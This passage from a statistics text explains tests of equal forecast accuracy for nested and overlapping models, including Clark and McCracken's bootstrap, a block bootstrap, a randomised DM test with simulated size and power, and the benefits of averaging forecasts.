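With more training data, $\hat\beta$ approaches zero, and so does $d_t$ in every period. The mean and standard error of the loss differential both approach zero, so the DM statistic approaches 0/0 and need not follow a normal distribution. In finite samples, the last term also favours the smaller model. With normal critical values, the test therefore usually selects the larger model too rarely.

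The problem concerns claims about variables. If a researcher trains both models once and then freezes them, $\hat\beta$ is a fixed nonzero number, so the two lists of forecasts differ and the ordinary DM test can compare them.

Clark and McCracken developed tests for nested models. One replaces the standard error with the larger model's mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE-F}=\frac{P\,\bar d}{\text{MSE}_2}$$

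where $P$ is the number of forecasts. Its distribution depends on the number of extra variables and on how the researcher splits the data. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, obtain critical values with a bootstrap that keeps the predictors fixed. For one-step forecasts it works like this:

1. Fit the largest model and save its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number from a standard normal distribution.
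3. Add the results to the fitted values of the smallest model. In the new series, the extra variables have no predictive value.
4. Repeat the whole forecasting exercise on the new series and record the test statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The critical value for a 10% test is the value that 10% of the recorded statistics exceed.

They compared this with resampling the forecast errors, which leaves the models unchanged. With resampled errors, a DM-type test at the 10% level rejected at most 1.2% of true null hypotheses. With their own bootstrap, it rejected 9% to 13% in two of three simulation designs, and 14% to 19% in the third, which had very persistent predictors.

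The difference in power is larger. One simulation compared a benchmark with 127 larger models, using 80 observations for the first estimates and 80 for forecasts. One of the extra variables had real predictive value. The DM-type test detected an improvement 43% of the time with the fixed-predictor bootstrap, but only 6% of the time with resampled errors. A researcher who used resampled errors to decide whether to keep the variable would nearly always have dropped it.

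Critical values from large-sample theory can instead make a test reject true null hypotheses too often. Doko Tchatoka and Haque (2020), in *On bootstrapping tests of equal forecast accuracy for nested models*, simulated the MSE-F test with one useless variable and correlated errors. At the 5% level, it rejected up to 10.6% of true null hypotheses for one-step forecasts from series of 50 observations. For four-step forecasts, it rejected up to 27.6%, and still about 12% with 500 observations. To correct this, they resample blocks of residuals from the smaller model and build new series from them. This imposes the null hypothesis while preserving correlation over time. Unlike Clark and McCracken's method, it does not hold past outcomes fixed when they serve as predictors.

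Two models can also overlap without being nested. One might use temperature and the other rainfall, with neither variable having any effect. A researcher does not know in advance whether this is the case, so it is unclear which critical values to use. Corradi and colleagues avoid the choice by adding random noise to the DM statistic:

$$\frac{\sqrt P\,\bar d+\eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum e_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2+\eta^2\,\frac1P\sum e_t^2}}$$

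Each $e_t$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. The noise hardly matters in large samples if the models differ, but if their errors coincide, it dominates and the statistic still follows a normal distribution. This table gives rejection rates at the 5% level when the first estimates use 100 observations.

| Models | Forecasts | DM, variance only | DM, Bartlett weights | Randomised test |
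|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping, equal accuracy | 300 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Not overlapping, equal accuracy | 300 | 15.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Unequal accuracy | 100 | 98.2% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Unequal accuracy | 300 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

The randomised test has the most accurate size, but it loses some power with 100 forecasts. If the models overlap completely, the result depends only on the noise, so two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions. Corradi and colleagues suggest repeating the draws and rejecting only if every repetition rejects. But with three repetitions, the false rejection rate for overlapping models falls to about 0.01%, and the test also loses power when the models are close to overlapping.

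### Using both forecasts

If neither forecast clearly wins, a forecaster can average them. Suppose the survey and bond forecasts of inflation, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92, have errors that average zero and a correlation of 0.8. The mean squared error of their average is

$$\frac{1.80+1.92+2\times0.8\sqrt{1.80\times1.92}}{4}=1.67$$

which is lower than either. The average beats the survey as long as the correlation is below about 0.94. With squared or absolute error, its loss in any period is also never higher than the mean of the two separate losses, so averaging protects against choosing the worse forecast.

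SMAPE does not give this protection. If 100 patients arrive and the forecasts were 100 and 300, the two SMAPE losses are 0% and 100%, with a mean of 50%. The average forecast, 200, has a loss of 66.7%.

Averaging helps most when the forecasts come from different sources or methods, such as a random forest and SARIMA. Two forests that differ only in their weather inputs make nearly the same errors. If their mean squared errors were equal and their errors had a correlation of 0.98, averaging the forecasts would lower the mean squared error by only 1%, and the hospital would still have to obtain the weather forecasts.
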